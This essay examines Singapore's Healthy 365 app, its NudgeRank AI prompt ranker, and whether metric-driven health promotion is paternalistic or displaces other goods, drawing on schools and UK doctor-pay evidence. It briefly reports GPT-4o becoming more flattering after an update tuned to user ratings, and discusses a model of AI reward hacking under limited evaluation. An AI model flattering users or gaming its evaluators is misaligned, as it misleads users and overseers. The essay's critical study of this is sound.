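Staff at CueZen, a health technology company, built NudgeRank. *NudgeRank* reports that the prompts go to users of a mobile app called Healthy 365, and that the system went live for selected users in July 2022 and for everyone a year later. The Health Promotion Board, a government agency, runs the app (Health Promotion Board, *Healthy 365 App Privacy Statement*). In 2026 the Board told Parliament that Healthy 365 had over 897,900 monthly active users and used AI to personalise its nudges. In March CueZen (2026) announced that the Board had renewed their collaboration and that CueZen's platform had delivered over 400 million personalised health interventions. The Board has also closed LumiHealth, a similar programme that it ran with Apple, and encouraged its users to continue on Healthy 365 (Health Promotion Board, *LumiHealth programme to conclude on 31 May*,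 2026).

The National Steps Challenge, which runs inside the app, rewards users for steps. In 2025, under the Health Promotion Board's *National Steps Challenge Terms and Conditions*, users earned 10 Healthpoints for a day with at least 5,000 steps and another 20 for half an hour of exercise vigorous enough to raise the heart rate. The rates may have changed since.

Steps beyond 5,000 earned nothing. The Board used to award more points for higher step counts, including 25 for 7,500 steps, according to MustShareNews' *National Steps Challenge Will Make It Tougher To Earn Reward Points*. In February 2023 it dropped the higher tiers and cut the daily maximum for steps and exercise combined from 80 points to 30 (Mothership, 2023). The health benefit of extra steps starts to shrink at around 5,000 to 7,000 a day, so the cap avoids one flaw of rewarding people by step count.

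The rewards are small. On HealthHub, the government's health website, 750 points buy a S$5 voucher, so someone who reached 5,000 steps every day for a year would earn about S$24. Since September 2025, people aged 40 and over have been able to spend points at double that value on premiums for MediShield Life, the national basic health insurance. At that rate, a year of 5,000-step days is worth about S$49, or 5 per cent of the S$903 premium that people in their fifties pay before subsidies. Yap (2026), in *85,000 residents redeem $4.8 million in MediShield Life premium discounts through Healthpoints*, reports that about 85,000 people claimed discounts in the first year of a three-year pilot, an average of roughly S$56 each. Only part of this came from steps, because people also earn points in other ways, such as buying healthier food and donating blood.

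### From health to opened prompts

The Health Promotion Board's *The Healthy 365 App* (2026) states that the Board's purpose is to foster good health and healthy living. Its steps challenge counts steps and minutes of exercise. The NudgeRank software ranks prompts by how likely people are to open or rate them. It therefore relies on a proxy for steps and exercise minutes, which are themselves proxies for the health it is supposed to promote.

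The Board's own experts write the prompts. For the main trial they wrote 96, of which 31 encouraged steps and 65 encouraged exercise. Fixed rules first decide which prompts suit a person, so that some go only to people over 60 who have been walking little. A neural network then scores each remaining prompt for each person. It draws on a large web of data about who has opened which prompts, along with more than 130 facts such as age group and recent step count. From these it learns a list of numbers **e**ᵤ for each user u and another list **e**ᵢ for each prompt i. The score is

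ŷᵤᵢ = **e**ᵤ · **e**ᵢ

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the user will probably open the prompt or rate it.

The system then removes prompts the person has received in the past week or recently marked as not useful, and sends at most one prompt a day. About 30 per cent of the time it replaces the chosen prompt with a random one from her list, which adds variety and lets it learn about prompts it would otherwise never send.

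To choose between versions of the network, the builders measured how often people interacted with its top three suggestions. The best version had an interaction rate of 6.5 per cent. The builders reasoned, correctly, that a prompt can't change what people do unless they read it, but the prompts people like to open may not be the ones that get them walking. HeartSteps, by contrast, learned from the steps people took after each suggestion. NudgeRank, as its builders described it in 2024, used step counts to decide which prompts were relevant but did not learn which ones led to more steps, so its interaction rate could rise without anyone walking further. The builders listed learning towards health goals as a future improvement.

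Steps are also only one part of health. CNA's *Singapore adults are getting more active, but eating more calories and salt* (2026) reports on national surveys in which activity improved but diet worsened. Nothing links either change to the prompts, and the Board also runs a nutrition programme. But anyone who judged the nation's health by its step count would have missed the worsening diet.

### What twelve weeks of prompts achieved

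The builders' headline result is that prompts raised daily steps by 6.17 per cent in a 12-week trial in 2023 with 84,764 people, but an appendix to *NudgeRank* shows that the percentage comes from only the 7,436 people who had joined just the physical activity programme. The other 77,328 had also joined the nutrition programme, and their daily steps rose much less. *Co-Pilot for Health* (Chiam, Lim and colleagues, 2024), a fuller report on the same trial, gives the result for everyone.

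| Group | People who got prompts | Daily steps with prompts | Daily steps without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity programme only | 7,436 | 3,088 | 2,909 | 179 (6.17%) |
| Activity and nutrition programmes | 77,328 | 3,900 | 3,827 | 73 (1.89%) |
| Everyone | 84,764 | 3,829 | 3,747 | 82 (2.2%) |

The average effect was therefore 82 steps a day, about a minute of walking and less than half the effect in PEARL after two months. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in a trial of this size, and the two groups had walked almost exactly the same amount beforehand.

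The people who ran the analysis had a stake in the result. *Co-Pilot for Health* has six authors, of whom four were CueZen employees and a fifth held shares in the company. The Board collected the data and approved the design but took no part in the analysis. To their credit, the authors published the smaller figures in full, though both abstracts give only the largest one.

Recorded steps fell in both groups, so the prompts at best slowed a decline. People who got prompts averaged 4,071 steps a day in the week before the trial and 3,820 in its last week, while the control group's average fell from 4,065 to 3,736.

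Even the gain of 82 steps a day may reflect, at least in part, more uploading rather than more walking. Chiam and colleagues acknowledge that a person's steps reached the Board only if she opened the app to upload them. One of the prompts urged people to do so: "Don't let your fitness data go to waste!" Over twelve weeks, 82 steps a day add up to about 6,900 steps. If days without an upload counted as zero, a prompt could produce the whole effect by getting each person to upload one more day's walking. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from extra uploads, and the exercise minutes can't either, because they reached the Board in the same way.

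The builders also report what they call a dose response, in which people who opened more prompts walked more. Those who opened none averaged 2,491 steps a day, and those who opened at least three averaged 4,445. But people chose whether to open the prompts. Someone keen on fitness would walk a lot even without them, and would also check the app often and open whatever it sends.

Such differences between people must explain most of the pattern in the trial. If opening prompts had caused the extra steps, the average for the whole group would have risen by about 480 steps a day, because about 16 per cent of people opened three or more prompts and another 19 per cent opened one or two. The difference from the control group was only 82 steps a day. The pattern also did not hold for exercise. In the final week, people who had opened no prompts and people who had opened at least three both recorded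 57 minutes.

About 64 per cent of trial participants opened no prompts in twelve weeks. Some will have read the message on their lock screens without tapping it. Still, most people evidently found the prompts easy to ignore. That is bad for the programme's effectiveness but should reassure anyone worried about coercion.

### Quong's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that a policy can be paternalistic without coercing anyone. He defines an act as paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's life with regard to a decision she faces, and is motivated by a negative judgement about her ability to handle that decision well even when she has the relevant information. He thinks perfectionist subsidies are usually paternalistic in this sense. If people have a fair share of money and know what a gallery offers, they can buy their own tickets.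 A state that subsidises the tickets instead of leaving people the money seems to assume that they would spend it badly. Quong objects that citizens are entitled to be treated as capable of running their own lives, so such a policy is wrong unless something outweighs the disrespect it shows them.

Healthpoints fit the argument rather well. The government pays people only if they walk, when it could instead send everyone S$24 a year and publish the evidence on walking. Zee Yoong Kang, a former chief executive of the Board, came close to stating the motive that Quong describes. In GovInsider's *How Singapore ‘nudges’ citizens to better health*, he says that people already know which habits are right and that the hard part is helping them follow through, so he evidently doubts that they will manage it alone.

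One perfectionist reply is that Singapore's means are mostly non-coercive, as Chan requires, since anyone who ignores the prompts forgoes only a few dollars. This reduces the harm, but it doesn't answer Quong, who objects to the state's motive, which can be insulting even when no one is forced to do anything.

Wall counts autonomy as part of a good life, and he has argued that people can't live autonomously without worthwhile options, which the state may help to supply. A government can build a riverside path without thinking badly of anyone's judgement, because no individual can build one alone. The same goes for the fitness trackers that the Board gives away. The prompts are harder to defend this way, because a message suggesting a walk doesn't give a person an option she lacked before.

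Mang would reply that the state may rely only on judgements that nearly everyone accepts, and that the value of health is surely one of them. On this view, the Board isn't replacing people's view of what matters with its own when it promotes health. Zee's remark that people themselves know these habits are right supports this reading. But agreement that health matters doesn't extend to how much it matters on a given evening. Gaus's smoker values health and still prefers to smoke, and a woman who stays in to finish a novel may have weighed her options perfectly well. The software can't distinguish her from someone who meant to go out and didn't.

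The discounts can also be defended without appealing to perfectionism. MediShield Life members share the cost of one another's large hospital bills, so each has some interest in the others' health. If a discount saved the fund more than it cost, it could be justified without judging anyone's competence. But an effect of 82 steps a day makes such savings doubtful, and the health ministry says the discounts are meant to encourage healthier lifestyles.

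Quong's definition is probably too broad. If a friend texts "Coming for a run?" because he knows you will otherwise stay on the sofa, he is acting on a low opinion of your willpower, but few people would feel wronged. Governments should be more careful than friends, because they deal with millions of people they don't know. But the example suggests that what matters is whether the doubt about your willpower is your own or someone else's. If you have told your friend that you keep skipping your runs, he is acting on your own judgement of yourself.

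### What a metric adds

Perfectionists usually defend policies such as museum grants, which leave open what visitors should get from the museum. A target of 5,000 steps, by contrast, defines a successful day for everyone. A nurse may reach it before lunch just by doing her job, while a man of 80 with bad knees may earn nothing for a walk to the market that took far more effort.

People can set their own goals for steps, exercise and sleep in the app, according to Smart Nation's *Healthy 365 App*. But under the 2025 terms, points depended on a common threshold, so a man with bad knees who set himself a goal of 2,000 steps and reached it would still have earned no points for walking.

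A metric also gives constant feedback. Most people rarely think about a museum grant, but they can see a step count on their wrist all day. One prompt in the trial told people that they had exercised less in the past seven days than in the week before, and urged them not to "throw in the towel". Someone who had spent that week nursing a sick child might reasonably resent this, though someone else might welcome the push.

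The third difference is the hardest to assess. A person can easily adopt the target as her own goal, and Nguyen explains why. A Fitbit presents its output as a score, so the wearer sees both how far she has walked and how well she is doing. People who accept the score get clear feedback and a simple way to compete. Nguyen quotes the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who calls measurement a form of governance in which people come to govern themselves by standards others have set.

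A step programme may change what its users want, which complicates the charge of paternalism. In the usual case, the state steers a person away from what she wants, and she can complain. If she has come to want 5,000 steps for their own sake, she no longer has a complaint and will probably say she approves of the programme. So approval from long-standing users is weak evidence that a programme respects their judgement, because the programme may have helped to form that judgement.

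CNA's podcast episode *Should we be rewarded for doing what's good for us?* (2026) asks whether good behaviour will end when the rewards do, and whether all these incentives could make Singapore more transactional. Both worries are in tension with Nguyen's. If people stop walking as soon as the points stop, they were walking only for the money, and their values are intact. One of Yap's interviewees, a 60-year-old homemaker, redeems points whenever she has enough because her premium is "so much higher now". She seems to treat Healthpoints as money off her insurance and shows no sign of confusing them with health.

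### Fitting a value to a life

Nguyen objects to adopting a metric unchanged because values need tailoring to the person. Most people start with a vague aim, such as being fit, and work out over time what it means for them. For him it includes losing the clumsy, broken feeling that comes from too many hours at a laptop. For someone else it might mean being able to carry a grandchild upstairs. An institution can't work with such descriptions because it needs a measure that stays the same from year to year, that many offices can use and that a database can store. Its metrics therefore tend towards whatever is easy to count at scale. A person who adopts such a metric unchanged has let the institution's needs shape her idea of health, even if the institution means well.

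NudgeRank is a good test of this argument because its builders advertise personalisation. The system has detailed data on each user and can detect that one person responds to competition and another to gentle reminders. It uses this data to choose the message, but the threshold for points stays at 5,000 steps. This is nearly the reverse of the tailoring Nguyen wants, since the system fits its persuasion closely to the person but hardly adapts the goal.

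Another government tool does better by giving users more choice, though it still doesn't let them decide what fitness is for. Synapxe (2026), Singapore's national health technology agency, describes an AI exercise planner in which users choose group or solo workouts, indoors or outdoors, and say which kinds of exercise they like and when they prefer to do them.

Nguyen is wary of calling the problem a loss of autonomy, because many people adopt metrics knowingly and willingly, and he still counts this as value capture. Nor can he object that the values come from outside, since most of our values begin with parents, teachers and friends, and we often develop them with other people. Groups can be captured too, as when a philosophy department that cares about curiosity ends up making its decisions by student evaluation scores. Nguyen distinguishes healthy borrowed values from capture by whether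 people keep adjusting them, so someone raised in a religion who reinterprets it for her own life has not been captured.

The obvious reply to the charge of paternalism is that people buy trackers because their will is weak. A man who has meant to exercise for ten years and never has may know exactly what he wants but need help doing it, and a vague ideal of bodily ease won't get him out of the door at six in the morning. Nguyen grants that a tracker can help. If the man chose the tracker himself, it is odd to describe him as a victim of anyone's low opinion of him.

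This reply is a strong argument for using a metric, but not for letting it settle everything. Under controlled use of a proxy, the man can aim for 5,000 steps every morning without thinking about it, as long as he sometimes stops to ask whether it is doing him any good. If it has only partly helped, he can keep the step goal and add others. Nguyen gives a similar example of a law school applicant who wants to work on immigration reform. She pays attention to the rankings because a well-ranked school will give her influence, but she will accept a lower rank for better training in activism.

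Weak will also makes the review harder. Someone who needs an app to get him to walk may well need it to prompt him to consider whether the walks are worth it. Healthy 365 could easily ask users every three months whether they feel better and offer to change or drop the goal. That would be a more respectful use of its prompts than another reminder to upload data.

The Board has changed its metric at least once, when it removed the higher step tiers in 2023. This looks like an institution controlling how it uses a metric, although cutting the maximum reward by more than half presumably also saved money.

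### When promotion by metric becomes paternalistic

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition", in which experts choose the aims. This distinction helps answer Quong's objection, because when a person asks for reminders, the doubt about her willpower is her own.

Healthy 365 falls between the two. Its users downloaded the app, and CueZen reports that all of them had agreed to receive personalised messages. But this consent is weak. Since September 2023, eligible people who accept the app's terms have joined the steps challenge without registering separately, though they can withdraw. Under the privacy statement, continuing to use the app after the rules change counts as accepting the new rules. Someone who installed it to collect points for healthy groceries could therefore start receiving messages about her steps without having decided that she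 wanted to walk more. A simple remedy would be for the app to ask users which goals they want help with and send messages only about those.

A user's authority to guide herself also depends on being able to refuse a prompt and have that refusal respected. If she gives a prompt a thumbs-down, NudgeRank withholds it for seven days and may then send it again. That pause is suitable if she was just in a bad mood, but too short if she really didn't want the prompt.

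Honesty matters as well, since a prompt that misleads people bypasses their judgement even if they can ignore it. One message in the trial told people that nine in ten active participants averaged 5,000 steps a day. People in the trial had averaged about 4,070, though the trial excluded those who already exercised as much as the Board recommends. The claim may be true under some definition of "active", but the reader has no way to tell. The builders also write that prompts must "be perceived to be coming from a human expert". Human experts wrote the messages, but software chose which ones each person received. A user who thinks an expert has looked at her record may defer to a prompt she would otherwise have ignored.

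On the whole the programme seems mildly paternalistic. It promotes a good that its users almost certainly accept, it caps the reward at a moderate level, and people can leave. It is paternalistic mainly in assuming that each user wants help with walking and in setting one threshold for all of them. The small benefit means that the prompts don't push people very hard, but also that the Board can't easily justify them by the good they do.

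The insurance discounts could change this judgement. The points were never a pure nudge, because they offered a financial reward for walking, but hardly anyone would change how they live for S$24 a year in vouchers. Premiums are different because they rise with age, just as walking tends to get harder. The health ministry will decide after the three-year pilot whether to make the discounts permanent. If it also made them much larger, the man with bad knees would pay noticeably more than his neighbour for the same cover because he couldn't reach 5,000 steps, and his freedom to ignore the prompts would be little comfort.

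## Whether piecemeal support turns into a ranking of goods

Mang argues that a state can promote friendship without implying that art or knowledge matters less, as long as it promotes many goods. Most of the AI systems described so far promote a single good, using whatever number was easiest to collect. If such numbers determine how much help each good gets, people may end up with the ranking that Mang's state was meant to avoid imposing. The six cases show how far this has happened.

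| Good | Proxy | Who sets it | How hard they push it | Lost or gained | Target changed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity (HeartSteps, PEARL) | Steps | Researchers | Gently, with a few prompts a day | About 210 extra steps a day; visible counts may reduce enjoyment | Yes, ADAPT rewards how activity feels |
| Understanding (Turkish school) | Correct practice answers | Teachers and software makers | Not at all in the trial | With GPT Base, practice scores rose and exam scores fell | No |
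| Friendship (Facebook) | Comments, reactions, reshares | The company | Hard, in every user's feed | More comments, probably more anger; effect on closeness unknown | Yes, "angry" reactions lost their points |
| Useful help (GPT-4o) | Thumbs-up ratings, usage | OpenAI | Hard enough to change the model in one update | More flattery | Yes, OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Flourishing as a whole | Benchmark scores | Universities and companies | Little so far | Effect on lives unknown | Designers keep revising the tests |
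| Health (Singapore) | Steps, opened prompts | A government agency and its contractor | Lightly, with one prompt a day and small rewards | 82 more recorded steps a day | Yes, the agency dropped the higher step tiers |

Targets did the clearest damage where a company pushed a proxy hard in its main product. The gentle step prompts did little harm or good. In four of the six cases, the people in charge later changed the target, so a bad proxy need not last, though Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding anger.

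### Distortion and displacement

A proxy can distort the good it stands for, as when practice scores rise while pupils learn less. It can also displace a different good, as when John and Shelley skipped the opera to get their steps in. Only displacement could produce a ranking of goods, since a bad measure of learning leads to bad teaching without placing learning above or below friendship.

The evidence for distortion is good, particularly the evidence from the Turkish school and GPT-4o. The loss of enjoyment in Etkin's pedometer experiments also counts as distortion, because enjoyment is part of what makes walking good.

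There is much less evidence for displacement. The strongest is the trial in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw others in person more often. But nobody has shown that a company's efforts to raise a usage metric caused the lost contact, which may have happened simply because the assistants were useful.

### The argument from measurability

Someone who suspects that displacement is common anyway could argue as follows.

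1. A promoter with limited resources spends them on what it can show to work.
2. To show that something works, it needs a measure.
3. Some goods are much easier to measure than others.
4. So support goes to goods according to how measurable they are, whatever they are worth.
5. Where goods compete for the same hours or money, the better-supported good tends to win, as it would if someone had ranked it higher.
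6. Nobody endorsed this ranking, and moderate perfectionism was supposed to avoid it.

Step 1 is true of learning algorithms almost by definition. HeartSteps could not have learned to suggest an opera, because doing so would not have raised its reward. Step 1 is less true of people. Governments pay for museums without proof that they improve visitors' lives, and Singapore's Health Promotion Board renewed its work with CueZen after a trial found only a tiny gain. Companies also promote what makes money, whether or not it helps anyone.

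Step 2 is true if "showing" means producing a number every few minutes, which is what an algorithm needs. But a person who decides once a year whether to keep a programme can use interviews, an exam or expert opinion.

Step 3 is right, although much of the difference is a matter of cost and delay. But step 4 doesn't follow directly from it. A good that is hard to measure may get no support, or it may get plenty of support through a bad proxy, and the argument covers only the first possibility. Facebook, for example, set out to promote friendship, which is about as hard to measure as any good in the table, and did so by counting comments.

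### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have a standard model of step 5. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of what their workers produce. Their leading example was a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and would instead drill the basic skills in the tests.

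Suppose a community centre employs a woman to get older residents walking and to help them make friends. She is happy to work 10 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them. The value of her work is 10√w + 10√f, where w is her hours on walking and f her hours on friendship, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The centre can count residents' steps but can't measure their friendships.

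| Pay | Hours on walking | Hours on friendship | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 44.7 |
| Tiny bonus for steps | 10 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Larger bonus | 12 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Very large bonus | 20 | 0 | 44.7 |

With a fixed wage, the centre can ask her to split her time evenly, and she has no reason to refuse. Any bonus for steps makes an hour of walking pay better than an hour of friendship, so she spends all her time walking. The centre would have to double her hours to get back to where it started, and would still have to pay the bonus.

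The centre could try to reward friendship too, perhaps by measuring it with a survey. But if the two bonus rates differ, the worker will work only on the task that pays more, so the rates have to be equal. A survey of friendship is also noisy, and a large bonus based on it would make her income depend on luck. If she dislikes that risk, the best the centre can do is pay a small bonus for both tasks. If the survey is worthless, the centre should pay no bonus for either.

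This example is extreme because her hours are perfectly interchangeable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the centre can measure walking exactly and friendship not at all, the best bonus for walking is

b = V₁ − kV₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of a little more walking and a little more friendship, and k is the amount of friendship work she gives up for each extra unit of walking work. With V₁ and V₂ both equal to 1, the best bonus is 0.5 if k is 0.5, and zero if k is 1. If walking work makes friendship work easier, k is negative. At k = −0.5 the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than the walking alone is worth. So the model doesn't condemn measures in general. It makes everything depend on whether the two goods compete.

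Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a system divides limited effort among many aspects of quality and that its evaluators check only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers want, drives the system's behaviour. An unchecked aspect then counts for only 1 − λ of its true worth. They prove that the system puts too little effort into unchecked aspects, and describe this as a structural result that no training method can remove.

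The size of the loss matters more than whether some loss is inevitable, though. In the community centre example, the system divides 10 hours of effort between walking and friendship, and its reward values walking correctly but ignores friendship. If λ is 0.5, the system spends 8 hours on walking and 2 on friendship, for a value of 42.4, only 5 per cent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, friendship gets about six minutes and the value falls to 34.6. Nobody has measured λ for a real assistant in this way, and Wang and Huang leave the experiments to later work. They also accept that the problem shrinks when checked and unchecked aspects improve together.

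The model also fits AI imperfectly because the main limit is the user's time. The worker at the community centre runs out of hours, but software can keep sending prompts about ten different goods. This undermines one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's best remedies, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company could build one app for walking and another for friendship, but the user would still have to fit both activities into the same free time.

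### Tested subjects and the arts in schools

Schools provide better evidence of displacement than AI does so far, because a school week has a fixed number of hours. From the 2002–03 school year, the No Child Left Behind Act made American schools test pupils every year and report whether they were making enough progress. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2013), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, compared states where this was new with states that already had a similar system, where the law should have changed less. Total teaching time in the core subjects did not change, but schools moved some of it from science and social studies to reading, which was tested.

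That is displacement, and the schools may have gained little from it. Dee and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them that found the law improved fourth-grade mathematics scores but found no improvement in fourth-grade reading. They also found no sign that the law had changed principals' stated priorities for their pupils' progress, even though school timetables had changed. This is what one would expect if a measure can reorder goods in practice without anyone changing their mind about what the goods are worth.

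The arts and free time seem to have been cut as well. Education Week (2008) reported on a national survey in which more than four in ten school districts had increased time for reading and mathematics while significantly cutting other subjects. The time came from science, social studies, the arts, physical education and recess, which is one of the few parts of the school day that children can spend with their friends. The survey relied on districts' own accounts and had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the study by Dee and colleagues.

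England tried something similar with the EBacc, a performance measure for schools introduced in 2010. It counts pupils who take English, mathematics, science, a language and a humanities subject, so schools get no credit under it for music or drama. According to The Independent, an official review concluded that the measure had "to some degree unnecessarily constrained students' choices" and reduced the time available for arts and vocational subjects. The government has agreed to scrap it, according to *Curriculum change in England* by Campaign for the Arts, which had campaigned for this.

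The review's own report, the Curriculum and Assessment Review, is more careful about the performing arts. It says many people attribute the decline of these subjects to measures such as the EBacc. But the share of pupils taking GCSE dance, an exam usually taken at 16, was only 2 per cent in 2015/16 and had fallen to 1 per cent by 2024/25. The report also mentions the shortage of specialist teachers and the cost of small classes. The EBacc probably hurt the arts, but it's hard to say by how much.

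Physical education in England shows both failures. Every pupil has to do it, and some also take an exam in it. Inspectors found that schools often teach the exam course better than the compulsory lessons and give it priority. Many teachers and others told the review that anatomy and physiology were taking time from physical activity in the compulsory lessons. If so, pupils are exercising less in order to study exercise, which distorts the good the exam was meant to support. Time spent on examined pupils may also leave less for the rest.

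### Rewarded and unrewarded care

Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid British family doctors for meeting targets, such as checking the blood pressure of patients with certain conditions. It originally had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income, a far stronger incentive than a S$5 voucher. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, comparing performance with what earlier trends predicted.

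| Kind of care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | +6.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Reward withdrawn | −10.7 points | −12.8 points |

The figures are median changes in percentage points. After three years, the rewarded care was barely better than the trend, and care that had never earned a reward was slightly worse than it. Ho and colleagues describe this decline as possible "crowding out". It was 4.3 points for simple tasks such as routine checks and close to zero for treatments.

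The evidence for displacement here is suggestive at best. The figure for unrewarded care comes from a single study of 19 indicators and depends on the assumption that care would otherwise have kept improving at its old rate. If improvement was slowing anyway, some of the 1.9 points is not a loss. On the other hand, the 19 indicators covered only things that doctors wrote down, which left out listening to a worried patient. Many practice staff told interviewers that they paid less attention to patients' concerns under the scheme, and patients reported slightly worse continuity of care.

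The scheme's payments are more relevant to the argument's last step. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 activities with the lives and years of healthy life each could be expected to save, and found no relation. The payments gave doctors a definite order of priorities that didn't match the benefit to patients. They may have reflected how much work each task took, which would be a reasonable way to set pay but an odd way to decide which patients to see first.

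### How much of the argument survives

Evidence from schools and surgeries supports step 5 fairly well. When a measure carries consequences, people put more effort into it and take some of that effort from other things. The evidence gives less support to step 4, the claim that support follows measurability. Science is as easy to test as reading, and English schools grade art and music, but those subjects lost out because of what officials decided to count. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* comes closer to the argument. It notes that payment schemes often reward easily measured things like blood sugar control and risk neglecting mental health care, which is harder to measure.

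Apps may promote walking more than friendship for reasons other than measurability. A phone can more easily get someone to walk than help her find a friend, and companies can sell step counters. A fair test would be whether support for a neglected good rises once an inexpensive, trustworthy measure of it appears. If it does, the lack of a measure was holding it back. If it doesn't, the reason was probably money or the difficulty of promoting that good.

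Step 6 also needs qualifying. Ministers deliberately ranked some subjects above others when they chose the EBacc subjects. In other cases, which seem to include most phone apps, somebody chose each measure but nobody compared the goods. That stops being an excuse once a company learns that its app is keeping people from their friends. If the company then leaves the app unchanged, it has accepted that ranking, even if it never meant to create it.

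The ranking also covers only particular evenings of one holiday. John and Shelley put steps above opera on those evenings, which doesn't commit them to putting health above art in their lives as a whole.

### Replies

Goods often help each other. When two friends walk together every morning, each gets exercise and company, so an app that gets them out of bed promotes both. Some medical evidence supports this. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* found that an unrewarded outcome improved when doctors treated it much like the rewarded ones. Where the treatment differed, it found no effect in either direction. Ho and colleagues also report "halo effects", in which rewarding doctors for advising one group of patients about smoking led them to advise other patients too.

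This is a serious objection to the view that promoting one good must set back another. But whether the goods help each other depends on how the system increases the user's step count. It can suggest a walk with a friend, or a walk instead of dinner with a friend. If both add 3,000 steps, an algorithm rewarded for steps gets the same reward for either. A designer who wants the system to promote exercise and friendship together has to build that in, for example by offering only walks that don't clash with the user's calendar.

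Another reply is that AI doesn't have to promote every good. Mang says that civil society sometimes promotes a good so well that the state needn't get involved, and he thinks critics should judge a government's policies as a package. He compares this to a student who pays college fees. She may have no use for the workshops on job interviews, but she benefits from the scholarships, so it would be silly to complain about the workshops alone. In the same way, offering a walking app doesn't devalue friendship if families, choirs and football clubs promote it.

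This seems right as long as the clubs are doing well. A government that relies on them can at least check on them and give a struggling choir a grant. Nobody has that responsibility for the apps on a person's phone. The AI itself can also draw people away from the other suppliers. The two-week trial suggests that AI assistants had already taken over a small part of what families used to provide.

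Defenders of measurement can argue that, without it, an official who funds whatever she feels is valuable may end up funding her friends, and nobody will be able to prove that the money was wasted. Measures can also show who is being badly served. The mathematics gains from No Child Left Behind were largest among Black, Hispanic and poorer pupils. The British doctors' scheme improved care most where it had been worst. England's exam scripts are anonymous, which protects pupils from a teacher's prejudices in a way that coursework does not.

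Dropping a measure has drawbacks too. England cancelled its national tests for 14-year-olds in 2008, and the Curriculum and Assessment Review found that the early years of secondary school now get less attention than the exam years. It proposes a short test in English and mathematics for pupils of about 13. Every school would eventually have to give the test, but the government would not publish schools' results, so teachers could find struggling pupils without "undue pressure". This reply is a persuasive defence of measuring things but a much weaker defence of rewarding whatever is measured, and the proposed test shows that results can be measured without being rewarded.

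The last reply comes closest to Mang's own view. Giving more support to one good doesn't mean thinking it worth more, just as a city may spend more on drains than on libraries without valuing drains more highly. Mang considers a state that has to choose between promoting relationships and promoting solitude. It can choose relationships because they matter a great deal to more people, and still accept that solitude is worth more for a hermit.

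That answers complaints about what unequal support implies, but the person who has stopped going to the opera may be complaining about its effects. More importantly, Mang's state could give the hermit a reason for its choice, such as "more people need this" or "we know how to help with this". "This was the one we could count" is a weak reason unless the promoter can add that counting was the only way to avoid doing harm or wasting money.

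### Telling neglect from displacement

An app neglects friendship if it ignores it, and displaces friendship if it leaves people with fewer friends than they would otherwise have had. Neglect is a much weaker complaint, since people don't expect an app such as a pedometer to help them find friends. Most of the existing evidence is not enough to distinguish neglect from displacement.

A simple test for step apps would be to repeat a trial like PEARL and ask everyone, before and after, how many evenings they had spent with friends and whether they had been to a concert. If the groups with and without the app gave similar answers, the app was failing to support those goods but not reducing them. The average effect would probably be tiny, because 210 extra steps a day take about two minutes. But an average could hide a few people like John and Shelley, so the researchers should also check whether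 the people who gained the most steps lost the most of these other goods.

The number of such checks grows quickly with the number of goods. A company that promoted six goods would have 30 possible side effects to look for, since promoting each one could harm any of the other five. It would make sense to start with pairs of goods that take up the same hours of the day.

Removing a target can be as informative as introducing one. In 2016 Scotland stopped paying its doctors under the national scheme, while England continued. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to compare selected kinds of recorded care in the two countries. The same comparison could show whether *unrewarded* care recovered in Scotland. If it did, the payments had been displacing it. If it did not, neglect would be the more likely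 explanation, although doctors might also have kept their old habits or spent the time on something else.

Researchers would have to collect the right data, however. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) studied 29 London practices that left the national scheme for a local one meant to encourage more holistic care. Data from the national scheme showed a small but statistically significant reduction in the practices' performance. Those data could show what the practices had lost by leaving, but not whether their patients were getting more holistic care.

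For chat assistants, the two-week break shows that people see others more when the whole product is taken away. A better experiment would add a third group that kept the assistant but lost its notifications, flattery and suggestions for what to ask next. If that group also saw more of their friends, the company's efforts to increase use would be to blame. If only the group without the assistant did, the cause would be that asking a machine is often easier than calling a friend or relative.
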